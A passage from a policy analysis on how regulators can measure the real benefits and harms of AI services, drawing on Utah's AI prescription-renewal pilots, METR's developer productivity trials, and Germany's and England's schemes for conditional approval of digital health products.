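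Participants also know whether they have the AI, so their expectations may affect how hard they work. This is a flaw if the study is meant to estimate what the model itself can do, but it may not be if the study is meant to estimate the effect on real users, who will have expectations too. Skill raises a similar issue. One interviewee thought complete beginners might gain little from AI at first but do well after six months of learning to use it.

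The comparator can also change. As AI spreads into ordinary software, "usual care" in a later study may already include much of what an earlier study tested, so two trials of equally good systems could find different benefits.

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts and interviewed 16, only one of whom worked at an AI company. The interviews therefore provide little information about the experiments that companies run privately.

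### When the model changes during a study

Several interviewees worried that a developer would update the model before their study ended. One described a public model that had been able to run code but later began refusing to, which meant researchers could unknowingly be comparing results from versions that behaved differently.

If a company updates the system for everyone at once, the randomized comparison remains valid, but it measures the average effect of a service that changed partway through. If some participants get the new version earlier than others, the result is harder to interpret. The company can prevent both problems by keeping one version available throughout the study, but it may have replaced that version by the time the overseer gets the results.

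*Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) shows how the results of one trial can set upper and lower limits on the estimated effects of later versions. The evaluator runs the new version on the cases from the trial and checks where its decisions match those of a version the trial tested. In the matching cases, the evaluator uses the outcomes recorded in the trial. For decisions the trial never tested, the evaluator assumes only that the outcome lies between the worst and the best possible.

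Suppose a new version of a renewal service makes the same decision as the old one for 90% of patients, and 80% of those patients got their medicine on time in the trial. The new version's overall on-time rate is then between 72%, if none of the other 10% get their medicine on time, and 82%, if all of them do. If the control group's rate was 75%, the new version's effect is between a loss of 3 percentage points and a gain of 7. If the two versions agreed on 99% of patients, the range would be only one point wide.

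This calculation assumes that people respond the same way to a given decision from either version. Clinicians may not, because they learn to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms. Chen and Oberst therefore assume only that, for a given alert, better overall performance never makes a patient's outcome worse. They recommend including several models in the original trial, which covers more of the decisions a later model might make. It also lets researchers check the assumption, because patients about whom two models agree shouldn't do worse with the better model.

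Their simulation also shows why an overseer shouldn't approve an update just because it is more accurate. One model alerts clinicians to the patients most likely to fall ill, whom they are already watching closely. Another misses those patients but alerts clinicians to less obvious cases, where an alert does more good. From the figures used in the simulation, the first model is right about 63% of the time and 48% of patients survive, while the second is right 48% of the time and 71% survive.

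In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) narrow the range by also assuming that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. They tested this in a simulation based on real data on judges' bail decisions, with outcomes scored from 0 to 1.

| New alert system | Width of range, earlier method | Width of range, new method |
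|---|---|---|
| Alerts for 80% of people, where the trial's system did so for 28% | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Retrained system that alerts for 46% | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| No earlier trial, cautious alerts | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| No earlier trial, frequent alerts | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The new method's ranges always contained the true value, but even the narrowest spanned the equivalent of 12 percentage points, more than the whole benefit of many useful services. They are therefore better for ruling out a disaster after an update than for confirming that a modest benefit remains. The method also works best when researchers know the correct answer for every case, which selective labels often prevent.

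Both methods suit systems that choose from a short list of actions, such as renewing a prescription or escalating it. They are harder to apply to a chatbot's conversations, because two versions will rarely give exactly the same reply. For chatbots, an evaluator may have to repeat a smaller trial or always keep a randomly chosen group on the waiting list, adding new people as others leave.

### Whether trials are too slow, costly or unethical

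Some trials take years, but Frontier Economics notes that others take only a few months. A study's length depends more on the outcome it measures than on its design. An evaluator can measure on-time renewals after one or two refills, but may have to wait years to see an effect on strokes, whether in a trial or a before-and-after study. A better objection to trials is that the system may change before the results arrive, which favours short trials with outcomes that respond quickly.

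Cost is an obstacle when researchers have to interview thousands of people, but much less so when pharmacy or hospital records already contain the outcome. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often launch products in phases anyway, so randomizing the order should add little expense. Skipping a trial can also be costly. Hospitals adopted early-warning systems widely despite little rigorous evidence, and a recent systematic review found only one patient-level trial, which showed no significant effect on transfers to intensive care.

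The ethical objection to a control group is that its members miss out on something useful. Frontier Economics recommends an ethics review for any design that withholds a service. The objection is strongest when good evidence of benefit already exists, or when people in the control group could come to serious harm, as with insulin. But usually nobody yet knows whether the service helps. Utah's Medical Licensing Board thought the AI service was the more dangerous option, so the state had little reason to assume that people left out of the pilot were worse off.

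A small pilot leaves most people out however places are assigned. A lottery gives every applicant the same chance, while first come, first served favours those who hear about the service early. Where a lottery is unacceptable, researchers can keep the service open to everyone and randomize who is encouraged to use it. Wilder and Zhou also argue that researchers who test systems on people owe it to them to learn as much as possible from the results, which is an ethical reason for a better design.

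Nolla Health's acne pilot in Utah would suit a waiting-list study. Its first two stages have room for 600 patients, and acne treatment can show results within about three months. If another 600 applicants waited that long, the study could detect a rise from 50% to 58% in the share whose skin had improved. It would also show how many of those waiting found treatment elsewhere, which would test the company's claim that its patients would otherwise go without care.

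## When the developer measures its own benefits

A waiting-list study like the one suggested for Nolla Health would give the state a fair comparison. But the company would probably run the study itself and decide which results to report, so it could overstate the benefit even if every number it published were true.

### Picking the best result

Suppose a company tracks ten measures, such as adherence, waiting time and satisfaction, and its service has no effect on any of them. If the company tests each one at the usual 5% significance level and the measures are independent, the chance that at least one shows a significant change by luck is

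1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Half of these chance changes will be for the worse, and the company is unlikely to advertise those. The last column of the table counts only improvements.

| Measures tested, none affected | Chance of at least one significant change | Chance of at least one significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |

Measures are often related, since patients who get a quick renewal also tend to be satisfied, and this usually makes at least one false positive somewhat less likely. But companies can also choose which patients and which months to report. Ten measures for four groups of patients over three periods give 120 results. If the service has no effect, an average of about three results will still be statistically significant improvements, whether or not the results are related.

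Skipping the significance tests makes it even easier to find something to report. Suppose a company compares 625 users with 625 similar people who don't have the service. It uses ten independent measures, and 70% of people normally do well on each. If the service does nothing, the best of the ten will still show a gain of about 4 percentage points on average. An overseer who sees only that figure can't tell that it was the best of ten.

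The choice of baseline period has a similar effect. Suppose 80% of patients renewed on time in the year before launch, but only 76% did in the last three months of that year, and 80% did after launch. The company can report a gain of 4 points over the last three months or no change from the full year. Recent data may be the better baseline, so the choice alone doesn't show whether the company made it before or after seeing the results.

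A simple correction for testing ten measures is to hold each one to a 0.5% significance threshold instead of 5%, which brings the chance of at least one false positive back down to about 5%. The overseer can apply this correction only if it knows how many results the company looked at.

### Leaving out outcomes and people

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026), an article on AI and US public law, describes a system that the Department of Homeland Security uses to flag travellers and cargo as possible threats. The department reported that the system exceeded its target on every performance measure, including uptime, the number of shipments examined, the value of drugs seized and the number of travellers denied boarding. None of these measures showed how accurate the system was or how often it flagged someone who posed no threat.

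Software companies face the same temptation, because AI can increase the amount of code while creating problems elsewhere. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual developers' gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster. These data can't show how much of the change AI caused. Still, a company that reported only the extra code would leave out much of what an overseer needs to know.

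A company's measurements can also leave out people. *Healthcare effects and evidence robustness of reimbursable digital health applications in Germany* (Sippli, Deckert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 23 trials that manufacturers used to win permanent approval for health apps. On average, 21.7% of participants in the app groups dropped out, compared with 11.8% in the control groups.

Drop-out at similar rates can make an app with no effect look beneficial. Suppose 100 people get an app and 100 don't, and 40 in each group improve. If 22 people who haven't improved leave the app group, 40 of the remaining 78, or 51%, have improved. If 12 people leave the control group at random, its improvement rate stays at about 40%. Anyone who analyses only those who stayed will conclude that the app adds 11 percentage points. Real drop-outs are more mixed, so the error would normally be smaller, but random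 assignment alone doesn't prevent it.

The same can happen with whole pilots. If a company tries its service in five cities and publishes results only from the most successful one, those results may be due mostly to luck.

### What users believe about their own gains

Companies often ask users how much a system helped them. A trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, shows how wrong the answers can be. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced programmers to list real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of the 246 tasks, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI.

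Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Beforehand, they had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts had also predicted a reduction, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

On these figures, a task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it. Afterwards, the programmer would think it would have taken 89 minutes without AI, and so believe they had saved 18 minutes when they had lost 11.

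The programmers also reported their own working times. They could say how long a task had taken, but they misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, and a benefit claim depends on that second estimate. Teladoc's patients faced the same difficulty when the company asked what they would have done without its service.

The 19% figure is now history. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind the models of late 2026, and they were experts working on code they knew very well. METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks:

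| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 of the same programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks the second trial probably understates the gain, because people increasingly refused to work without AI. Some programmers declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Participants who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

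The first trial had some of this problem too. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had avoided submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to adjust for such choices in the second trial. Its estimate of the gain rose from about 6% to 20%, but the author had deliberately picked assumptions that favoured a large effect.

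The more people like a tool, the harder it is to find a control group. This is a good reason to run the comparison early in a pilot, before users depend on the tool.

Even a correct estimate of time saved can overstate the benefit. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in their work's value were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. One likely reason is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive chart that their project didn't really need. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of added value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their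 gains.

Users can also like a tool that saves no measurable time. Ho and colleagues describe a randomized trial that Stanford researchers ran with Colorado's labour department. It tested an AI tool that helps staff establish the facts of benefit claims. Staff liked the tool, and results were better than in the past, but the tool saved no time compared with the control group. It may have made decisions more consistent, which could be valuable. A company with only a satisfaction survey and last year's figures would have reported time savings that the tool hadn't produced.

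### Evidence from company-funded research

Medical research gives the best idea of how much a sponsor's interest affects a study's findings. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded ones were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60% of the other studies found that the product worked, for example, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of the company-funded ones did.

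Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. Company-funded studies randomized and followed up patients similarly to other studies, and were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received the treatment). The checks may miss other choices, such as using a weak comparator or not publishing a disappointing study. Some of the gap could be innocent, because companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of products that are likely to work. But the conclusions of company-funded studies also matched their own results less often than those of other studies, which is harder to excuse.

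An overseer can't correct for this by taking a fixed percentage off every company's claim. The ratio of 1.27 describes how often results are favourable, not how large the claimed benefits are, and the reviewers could not combine the evidence on size.

Outsiders can rarely check the results for themselves. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary trials, because researchers tend to cite successes. Only five of the 409 trials had openly available data.

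Evidence about clinical AI is much more limited. OpenAI's study of AI Consult in Nairobi reported a clearer benefit than the later trial with outside funding, but the two had different main outcomes, and one pair of trials isn't enough to show that funding caused the difference in reported benefit.

The German app trials are a larger collection of developers' evidence, although many of the apps don't rely on AI. All 23 trials reported significant benefits of medium to large size. But Sippli and colleagues looked only at permanently approved apps, which must demonstrate a benefit to get that approval, so their selection favored positive results. They also found a high risk of bias in how 21 of the trials measured outcomes and in how 15 handled missing data.

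### Why overseers still rely on developers

Overseers still have good reasons to use developers' data. The developer knows which version each patient used, what the patient told the system and when the system escalated a request. The developer can also easily randomize access. Ho and colleagues point out that technology companies already run experiments on details as minor as the colour of a button.

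Outside studies cost more and take longer to arrange. In its first trial, METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour for a total of about 490 hours, or roughly $74,000. A small pilot can't cover that much from its own revenue. At $4 a renewal, the 1,250 patients in the first two phases of Doctronic's pilot would bring in $5,000 if each renewed once.

Surveys are also useful, despite their errors. METR recommends them because they are cheap, reach many kinds of workers and are easy to run inside AI companies. It also suggests asking managers, who may judge the gains more soberly than the people using the tools.

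Outsiders can be biased too. An insurer may want to avoid paying for a service, and a professional body may want to protect its members' work. The developer's interest is therefore no reason to discard its data, especially if, like Waymo, it publishes enough for others to repeat the analysis. An overseer can let the developer collect the data but take away most of its freedom to choose among the results.

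### Taking away the freedom to choose

The easiest safeguard is a written plan, filed before the pilot starts. It should name one main outcome, the comparator, the period, any groups the company will report separately, and how the analysis will treat people who drop out. The company can still look at other results if it labels them exploratory. Someone has to compare the final report with the plan, or departures from it could go unnoticed.

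Without a published plan, outsiders can't make that comparison. Kolominsky-Rabas and Dietzel (2025), in *PD19 Next Generation Methods*, assessed trials of six German apps and found that most had no protocol published in advance. Readers therefore couldn't check whether the manufacturers had picked the most favourable analysis.

The overseer should also have a say in what counts as success, because an organisation that sets its own targets can change them to ones it can meet. Ho and colleagues give the example of the US Social Security Administration, which aimed to process disability claims in an average of 164 days in 2023 but took 218. It then set its 2025 target at 215 days.

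Access to the raw data is the next safeguard. With a record for every patient, including those who left, the overseer can rerun the analysis and try other periods and comparators. Contracts sometimes restrict this kind of checking. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly bought an AI product under terms that banned any "test or review" of it, until last-minute negotiations removed the ban. Utah's agreement with Doctronic is much better in this respect, because the state can demand relevant information. Even with full access, though, the overseer can't analyze outcomes that the company never recorded.

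Blinded outside reviewers help when the outcome involves judgement. In a waiting-list study of Nolla's service, patients would know whether they had received treatment, and those still waiting might rate their skin more harshly. Dermatologists with no ties to the company could grade photographs without knowing which patients had been treated. Their grades would be stronger evidence than a review by the company's own doctors, like the one in Doctronic's first phase. Blinded review works less well when the AI changes the records, because reviewers may reward better notes instead of better care.

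The strictest option is to have an independent evaluator run the whole study, but independence depends partly on who chooses and pays the evaluator. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment on pollution audits in India by the economist Esther Duflo and others. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Because these changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

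An AI overseer could copy the arrangement by charging companies a fee, pooling the money and assigning the evaluators itself. The fee would have to depend on a company's size, or it would keep small firms out. Ho and colleagues also suggest a philanthropic fund, modelled on the support that helped create MDRC, a nonprofit that has run randomized trials of American social programmes since the 1970s. Governments could also pay, but legislators often ask for evaluation without funding it. The US Treasury has more than 100,000 staff, but fewer than five work full-time on evaluation.

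### Germany's deadline for proving a benefit

Germany has tried a compromise in which the developer of a health app can sell it first but has to prove a benefit by a deadline. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe approved apps, known as DiGA, for conditions such as depression, back pain and obesity, and statutory health insurance pays for them.

A manufacturer applies to the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM), which has three months to decide. If the app is low-risk and has promising early evidence, BfArM can list it provisionally for 12 months and extend the listing to 24. Insurers pay for the app during this time. The manufacturer has to complete a study in Germany that compares the app with a realistic alternative. If the study doesn't show a benefit, the app is supposed to lose its listing.

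Manufacturers can try to prove either a medical benefit or an improvement in how care works. The second category includes better access and adherence, which Utah also lists as examples of benefits. But only one of the 23 trials that Sippli and colleagues reviewed addressed that category.

GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the association of Germany's statutory health insurers, gives the results up to the end of 2025:

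| How the app entered the list | Apps |
|---|---|
| Permanently, with proof from the start | 14 |
| Provisionally | 60 |
| – later confirmed | 34 |
| – removed | 16 |
| – still on trial | 10 |

About a third of the provisional apps whose trial period had ended had been removed (16 of 50). This is strong evidence for the scheme, because a rule that never removed anything would be a formality. A fifth of the confirmed apps also kept their place only with a narrower scope. But removal doesn't prove that an app was useless. Of the 11 removals that Sippli and colleagues counted by June 2025, six were for lack of evidence, four were at the manufacturer's request, and one was because the manufacturer couldn't complete its trial.

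The deadline has been hard to enforce. BfArM removed the migraine app sinCephalea after 24 months because it saw no proof of benefit, but a court ordered the app back onto the list while the manufacturer challenged the decision. The trial listing lasted more than three years, at €690 per prescription, before another court decision led to the app's removal in January 2026. By then the manufacturer was insolvent, and insurers may lose over €10 million in repayments.

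The payment rules make such delays expensive for insurers. Manufacturers set their own price for the first year, which now averages €544, while the prices insurers later negotiate average €227. Insurers can reclaim the difference only from the thirteenth month. They paid nearly €8 million in first-year costs for apps that BfArM later removed, and they have no right to recover that money. Insurers want to abolish provisional listing.

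Manufacturers disagree. The *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026), from the manufacturers' association Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, emphasises that every permanently listed app is supported by a randomized trial. The device industry group BVMed called the insurers' conclusions one-sided and said that some of the evidence requirements were unclear or very demanding. Both sides have money at stake, but lowering the provisional price could address the insurers' complaints about cost without giving up the trial period.

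The quality of the trials is a more basic problem. *Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications* (Zapp, Mielitz and colleagues, 2026) summarises 16 publications on this evidence. One of them covered 39 randomized trials, 29 of which were unblinded or gave no information about blinding. Of 36 trials that described their control group, 22 used a waiting list. Most relied on patients' own ratings. Patients who know they have a new app may rate their health more hopefully than those still waiting for it, so these trials could show a benefit even if the app did nothing. Some researchers suggest giving the control group a placebo app.

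Germany is stricter with drugs than with apps. When a new drug comes onto the market, a public committee decides which standard treatment to compare it with and which outcomes matter, whereas app manufacturers choose both themselves. The app scheme forces companies to produce a comparison but leaves them much of the freedom that makes self-measured benefits unreliable.

New rules will require manufacturers to report how much patients use their apps, how satisfied they are and how healthy they feel, with the first data due in April 2027. According to MedtecLIVE, a trade fair for medical technology, BfArM will also publish its reasons for removing an app. This should help future applicants. The data from app users will be of little use for estimating counterfactual benefit unless someone collects the same information from patients without the app. Insurers and manufacturers both oppose the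 reporting requirement because they consider it bureaucracy and expect to learn nothing from it.

### England's early value assessments

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and technology, introduced early value assessments in 2022. A committee reviews the existing evidence and can recommend that hospitals use a product while its developer gathers more. NICE also publishes a plan that identifies gaps in the evidence and suggests studies to fill them. Companies must confirm every year that the work is under way, and NICE can withdraw its recommendation if it isn't.

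In January 2025, NICE recommended four AI systems for spotting broken bones on X-rays on these terms. In 2023, it had wanted more research before wider use of AI that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays.

The main advantage over the German scheme is that a public body writes the questions, so a company can't quietly replace a hard one with an easy one. But NICE can accept observational studies in its plans, and these are more open to confounding than Germany's randomized trials. A conditional recommendation also doesn't oblige the health service to pay for the product, which protects public money but may leave a small company without the income to fund its study. A stronger scheme would combine the two. The overseer would choose the comparator and main outcome, and the company would receive a modest provisional price and face a firm deadline.

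### What the law already allows

American agencies may not need new legislation to demand better evidence. Ho and colleagues argue that existing federal law already supports continuing evaluation of the AI systems that agencies use, and they point to three sources of authority:

- The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals and compare their results with them.
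- The Evidence Act of 2018 requires agencies to plan evaluations of their important programmes, and official guidance on the act treats randomized trials and similar designs as the gold standard.
- Procurement rules let agencies test a product before buying it and make the supplier responsible for showing that it meets the contract.

The article acknowledges that agencies have made little use of these powers. For example, the Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI applications affecting people's rights in 2024, but its evaluation plan for 2025 didn't mention AI. The most specific requirements for AI come from White House guidance, which a later administration can withdraw. The article makes a good case that agencies have the authority to evaluate, but its examples suggest that authority achieves little without staff and money.

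Ho and colleagues also answer the objection that evaluation slows innovation. They argue that clear tests give products that work an advantage over products with good marketing, and help buyers adopt useful products sooner. This is plausible for large purchases, though a small company might run out of money while waiting for results.

These federal laws mainly cover what agencies run or buy, so they don't reach a company that sells prescriptions to patients under a state waiver. Utah's own code could help. It directs the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to set a learning agenda, a list of AI questions to study before recommending policy, according to the office's *Policy Work*. The office could add a question about whether AI renewals prevent gaps in treatment, and then require the necessary data in its agreements.

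In 2025, the Aspen Policy Academy, a nonpartisan training programme, proposed a framework for the state based on values such as integrity, openness and respect for local culture. Government Technology's *Aspen Institute Unveils AI Transparency Suggestions for Utah* reports that the framework was meant to standardise how the office assesses companies in its sandbox. The academy also advised the office to publish its criteria and a list of participants.

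StateScoop's *Utah partnered with a nonprofit to boost its AI governance* reports that the office had not decided whether to formally adopt the framework, but had already produced checklists for questioning vendors and templates for assessing risk. The framework focuses mainly on fairness, transparency, privacy, accountability and human involvement. These matter for public trust, but a system could do well on all of them and still leave patients no better off than before.

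According to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, a second Aspen proposal, made in 2026, would have companies in Utah's sandbox sign a pledge to publish the findings of investigations into AI failures. The state could ask for the same pledge on benefits, so that each company commits to publishing its main result before knowing whether it is favorable.

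## How an overstated benefit can excuse an unmeasured harm

Once an overseer has an estimate of the benefit, it still has to decide whether the benefit justifies the harm. The usual method is to put both on one scale:

net benefit = benefit − (weight × harm)

The weight is the number of units of benefit that make up for one unit of harm. If an overseer thinks a serious medication error is as bad as three hospital admissions, the weight is 3. A service is worth allowing only if the net benefit is above zero, so the most harm an overseer should tolerate is the benefit divided by the weight. A developer that overstates the benefit fivefold raises that limit fivefold, even if everything it reports about harm is true.

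Suppose a developer claims that its renewal service prevents 10 hospital admissions per 10,000 renewals and reports one serious harm. If a harm is as bad as an admission, the net benefit is +9. But suppose the service prevented only two admissions, and the reporting system caught only one of five serious harms. The net benefit is then −3.

| | One harm, as reported | Five harms, the true number |
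|---|---|---|
| 10 admissions prevented, as claimed | +9 | +5 |
| Two admissions prevented, the true number | +1 | −3 |

The service still looks worthwhile if an auditor corrects only one of the errors. If one auditor checked only the benefit and another only the harm, and each used the developer's figure for the other quantity, both would approve a service that does more harm than good.

The weight is a value judgement, so an overseer should choose it before seeing the results. With a weight of 3, the claimed net benefit would be +7, but the true net benefit would be −13.

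Harm should also be measured against a comparator. If the patients' own clinics would have caused four of the five harms by renewing the same prescriptions, the service added only one, and its net benefit is +1. A developer can fairly ask for this correction, but making it requires the same kind of comparison group as a benefit claim.

### Projected benefits and reported harms

Supporters of a new service often estimate its benefit from the size of a national problem but count its harms from complaints. In a memorandum of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) cited estimates that medication non-adherence is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending. Earlier, about three months after the launch, the office had written that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents.

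The first figure covers everyone in the country who doesn't take their medicine as prescribed, while the second covers only the patients of one small pilot whose problems somebody noticed. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so its proportional share would be around 1,250 deaths a year. Compared with that number, almost any renewal service with no reported incidents looks worthwhile, even though a service with a few hundred patients could prevent very few of those deaths.

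Utah law has a similar imbalance. To qualify for an agreement under the *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), a company must show that its technology offers "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh identified risks". The company can therefore count benefits that are only possible, while risks that nobody has identified are left out. This test is workable for starting a small pilot, when there are no results yet, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to extend one. The act leaves the criteria for extensions to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

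FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) applies the same standard to benefits and risks. "Probable" benefits and risks generally exclude theoretical ones and need support from valid scientific evidence. By that standard, the national death toll would not count as a benefit of the service until someone had estimated how many of those deaths the service prevents.

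### Why reports miss harm

Ascertainment is the share of actual events that the monitoring system detects. It can be low even when everyone is honest. Suppose a patient's kidney function has declined, the AI renews a drug that is no longer safe for them, and the patient faints and goes to hospital. The office will learn of the harm only if someone suspects the drug, finds out that the AI renewed it, and reports the case. If each step happens 60% of the time, the office will learn of about 22% of such harms (0.6³).

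Utah's pilots depend heavily on reports of this kind. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, Legion Health's monthly reports must include complaints and adverse outcomes, much like Doctronic's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it verifies companies' key figures. Verification can show whether a company reported the harms it knew about, but it is less likely to find harms the company never heard of. Some harms don't produce an incident. The Medical Licensing Board worried about patients staying on outdated treatment for months or years, and few of those patients would know they had anything to report.

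During Phase One, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has a better source of evidence, because the reviewing doctor can reject a dangerous renewal. The office reported that none of the disagreements between doctors and the AI had a risk rating above "minor-to-moderate". This is useful evidence about mistakes that a doctor can spot from the information the AI collects. But in Phase Three, when the risk will be higher, doctors will review only 5% to 10% of renewals, so their reviews will catch at most about one unsuitable renewal in ten.

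An evaluator can estimate ascertainment by comparing two sources. Suppose the company's reports list six serious harms, a search of hospital records finds ten, and three appear in both. The company's reports include three of the ten harms found in hospital records, or 30%, which suggests a total of about 20 (6 ÷ 0.3). This assumes that the two sources find harms independently. If both tend to find the most severe cases, the true total is higher.

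It is often better to compare all hospital admissions and deaths among users with those among similar people without the service, because nobody then has to work out which individual events the AI caused. But a small increase in harm is hard to distinguish from chance.

### What an absence of reported harm can rule out

If a harm occurs in a proportion p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

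highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

With no events reported in 250 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%. If the monitoring system detects only one event in five, the true rate could be as high as 6%, because that would produce the same number of reports as a 1.2% rate if every event were detected.

| Renewals with no reported serious harm | Highest plausible rate if every harm is detected | Highest plausible rate if one in five is detected |
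|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.15% |

The service in the opening example caused five harms per 10,000 renewals, enough to outweigh its true benefit. Ruling out a rate that high would take 6,000 renewals with no detected harm if every harm were detected, and 30,000 if one in five were. The office said nobody had reported a serious incident, but it didn't say how many renewals there had been.

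A rate of 6% is unlikely. Patients in the pilot are renewing drugs they have already taken, usually without serious trouble, so the true rate is probably much lower. But this expectation comes from general knowledge about the drugs, and 250 uneventful renewals add little evidence for it.

Utah's revised rule helps with this by requiring 250 renewals for each group of medicines before that group can move to Phase Two. If ten groups each had 250 renewals and no serious harm, the upper limit on the rate of serious harm for all the medicines together would be 0.12%, assuming every serious harm was detected. The limit for any one group would still be 1.2%, which matters most for riskier drugs such as blood thinners.

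### Utah's memorandum of 6 May 2026

The memorandum provides the most detailed public account of how Utah weighs benefit against risk. It addresses whether Doctronic should have to consult the medical record held by a patient's usual provider. The AI already checks pharmacy data, but a full record could also include laboratory results, new diagnoses and notes that a doctor had stopped a drug. For example, a patient on an antidepressant may since have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and not mention it to the chatbot.

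The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options:

- **Option A** would allow an AI renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the record or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment.
- **Option B** would make Doctronic recommend these steps, but patients could decline both and still get a renewal. Doctronic would record their reasons.
- **Option C** would leave the pilot unchanged.

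The office recommended Option B. It argued that requiring records would add little safety, partly because Doctronic's list of about 190 medicines already excluded those for which a record matters most. It also pointed out that Option A could shut out people with no regular provider, who may have the most to gain.

Later parts of the same memorandum weaken the argument about the list. The office asks for current laboratory results before the system releases the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, and for a blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone. All four drugs were on the list. The list also included flecainide, one of the heart drugs that increased deaths in the CAST trial. The office proposed removing flecainide and has since done so. These changes are sensible, but they mean the original list included drugs for which a patient's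 record could matter a great deal.

The office also argued that clinicians and pharmacists often renew prescriptions without a full record. But it called this comparison "not a complete defense of the Doctronic model", because emergency doctors can examine a patient and pharmacists may know their customers. It added that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's service deals with, and that there is little national data on how thoroughly clinicians review renewals. The office may be right that the AI's information is comparable to that of existing channels, but this is not evidence that patients do equally well.

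The 125,000 deaths appear in a section on the pilot's mitigating features. Two of the four features listed, the restricted list of medicines and the state's oversight, make harm less likely. The other two, the national burden of non-adherence and the benefits that the pilot might demonstrate, don't make any renewal safer. They are possible reasons to accept a risk, and they should be part of the assessment of benefits, with an estimate of how much the service contributes.

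The office came close to asking for that estimate when it wrote that a safety analysis must weigh the "marginal harms reduced by improved access", which is the right quantity. But 125,000 is a total, not a marginal figure, and Firlik could not find a calculation behind it.

Finally, the office judged that the limited remaining risks were "likely to be outweighed by the value of the data" from the pilot. It acknowledged that nobody could yet be confident about the service's safety and effectiveness, partly because of an "unknown self-selection bias in users". It expected the pilot's monitoring to provide the missing evidence.

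### What the data would be worth

The argument from learning can be strong. Suppose an overseer thinks a service is equally likely to have a net benefit of +5 or −3 per 10,000 renewals, and must decide whether to allow a million renewals. If it decides now, it should allow them, because the average is +1 per 10,000, or +100 in total. A perfectly accurate study would let it allow the service only if the net benefit was positive. The overseer would then have an even chance of gaining 500 or nothing, for an average of 250.

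| Evidence before the decision | Average net benefit over a million renewals | Value of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | +100 | 0 |
| Study whose results look the same either way | +100 | 0 |
| Study that gives the right answer four times in five | +170 | 70 |
| Study that always gives the right answer | +250 | 150 |

If the service turned out to be bad, a pilot with 10,000 renewals would do an expected net harm of 3. That is small compared with the value of the evidence, which is 70 or 150, even after subtracting the cost of the study. But a pilot has no value for this decision, however much data it collects, if its results would look the same whether the service was good or bad.

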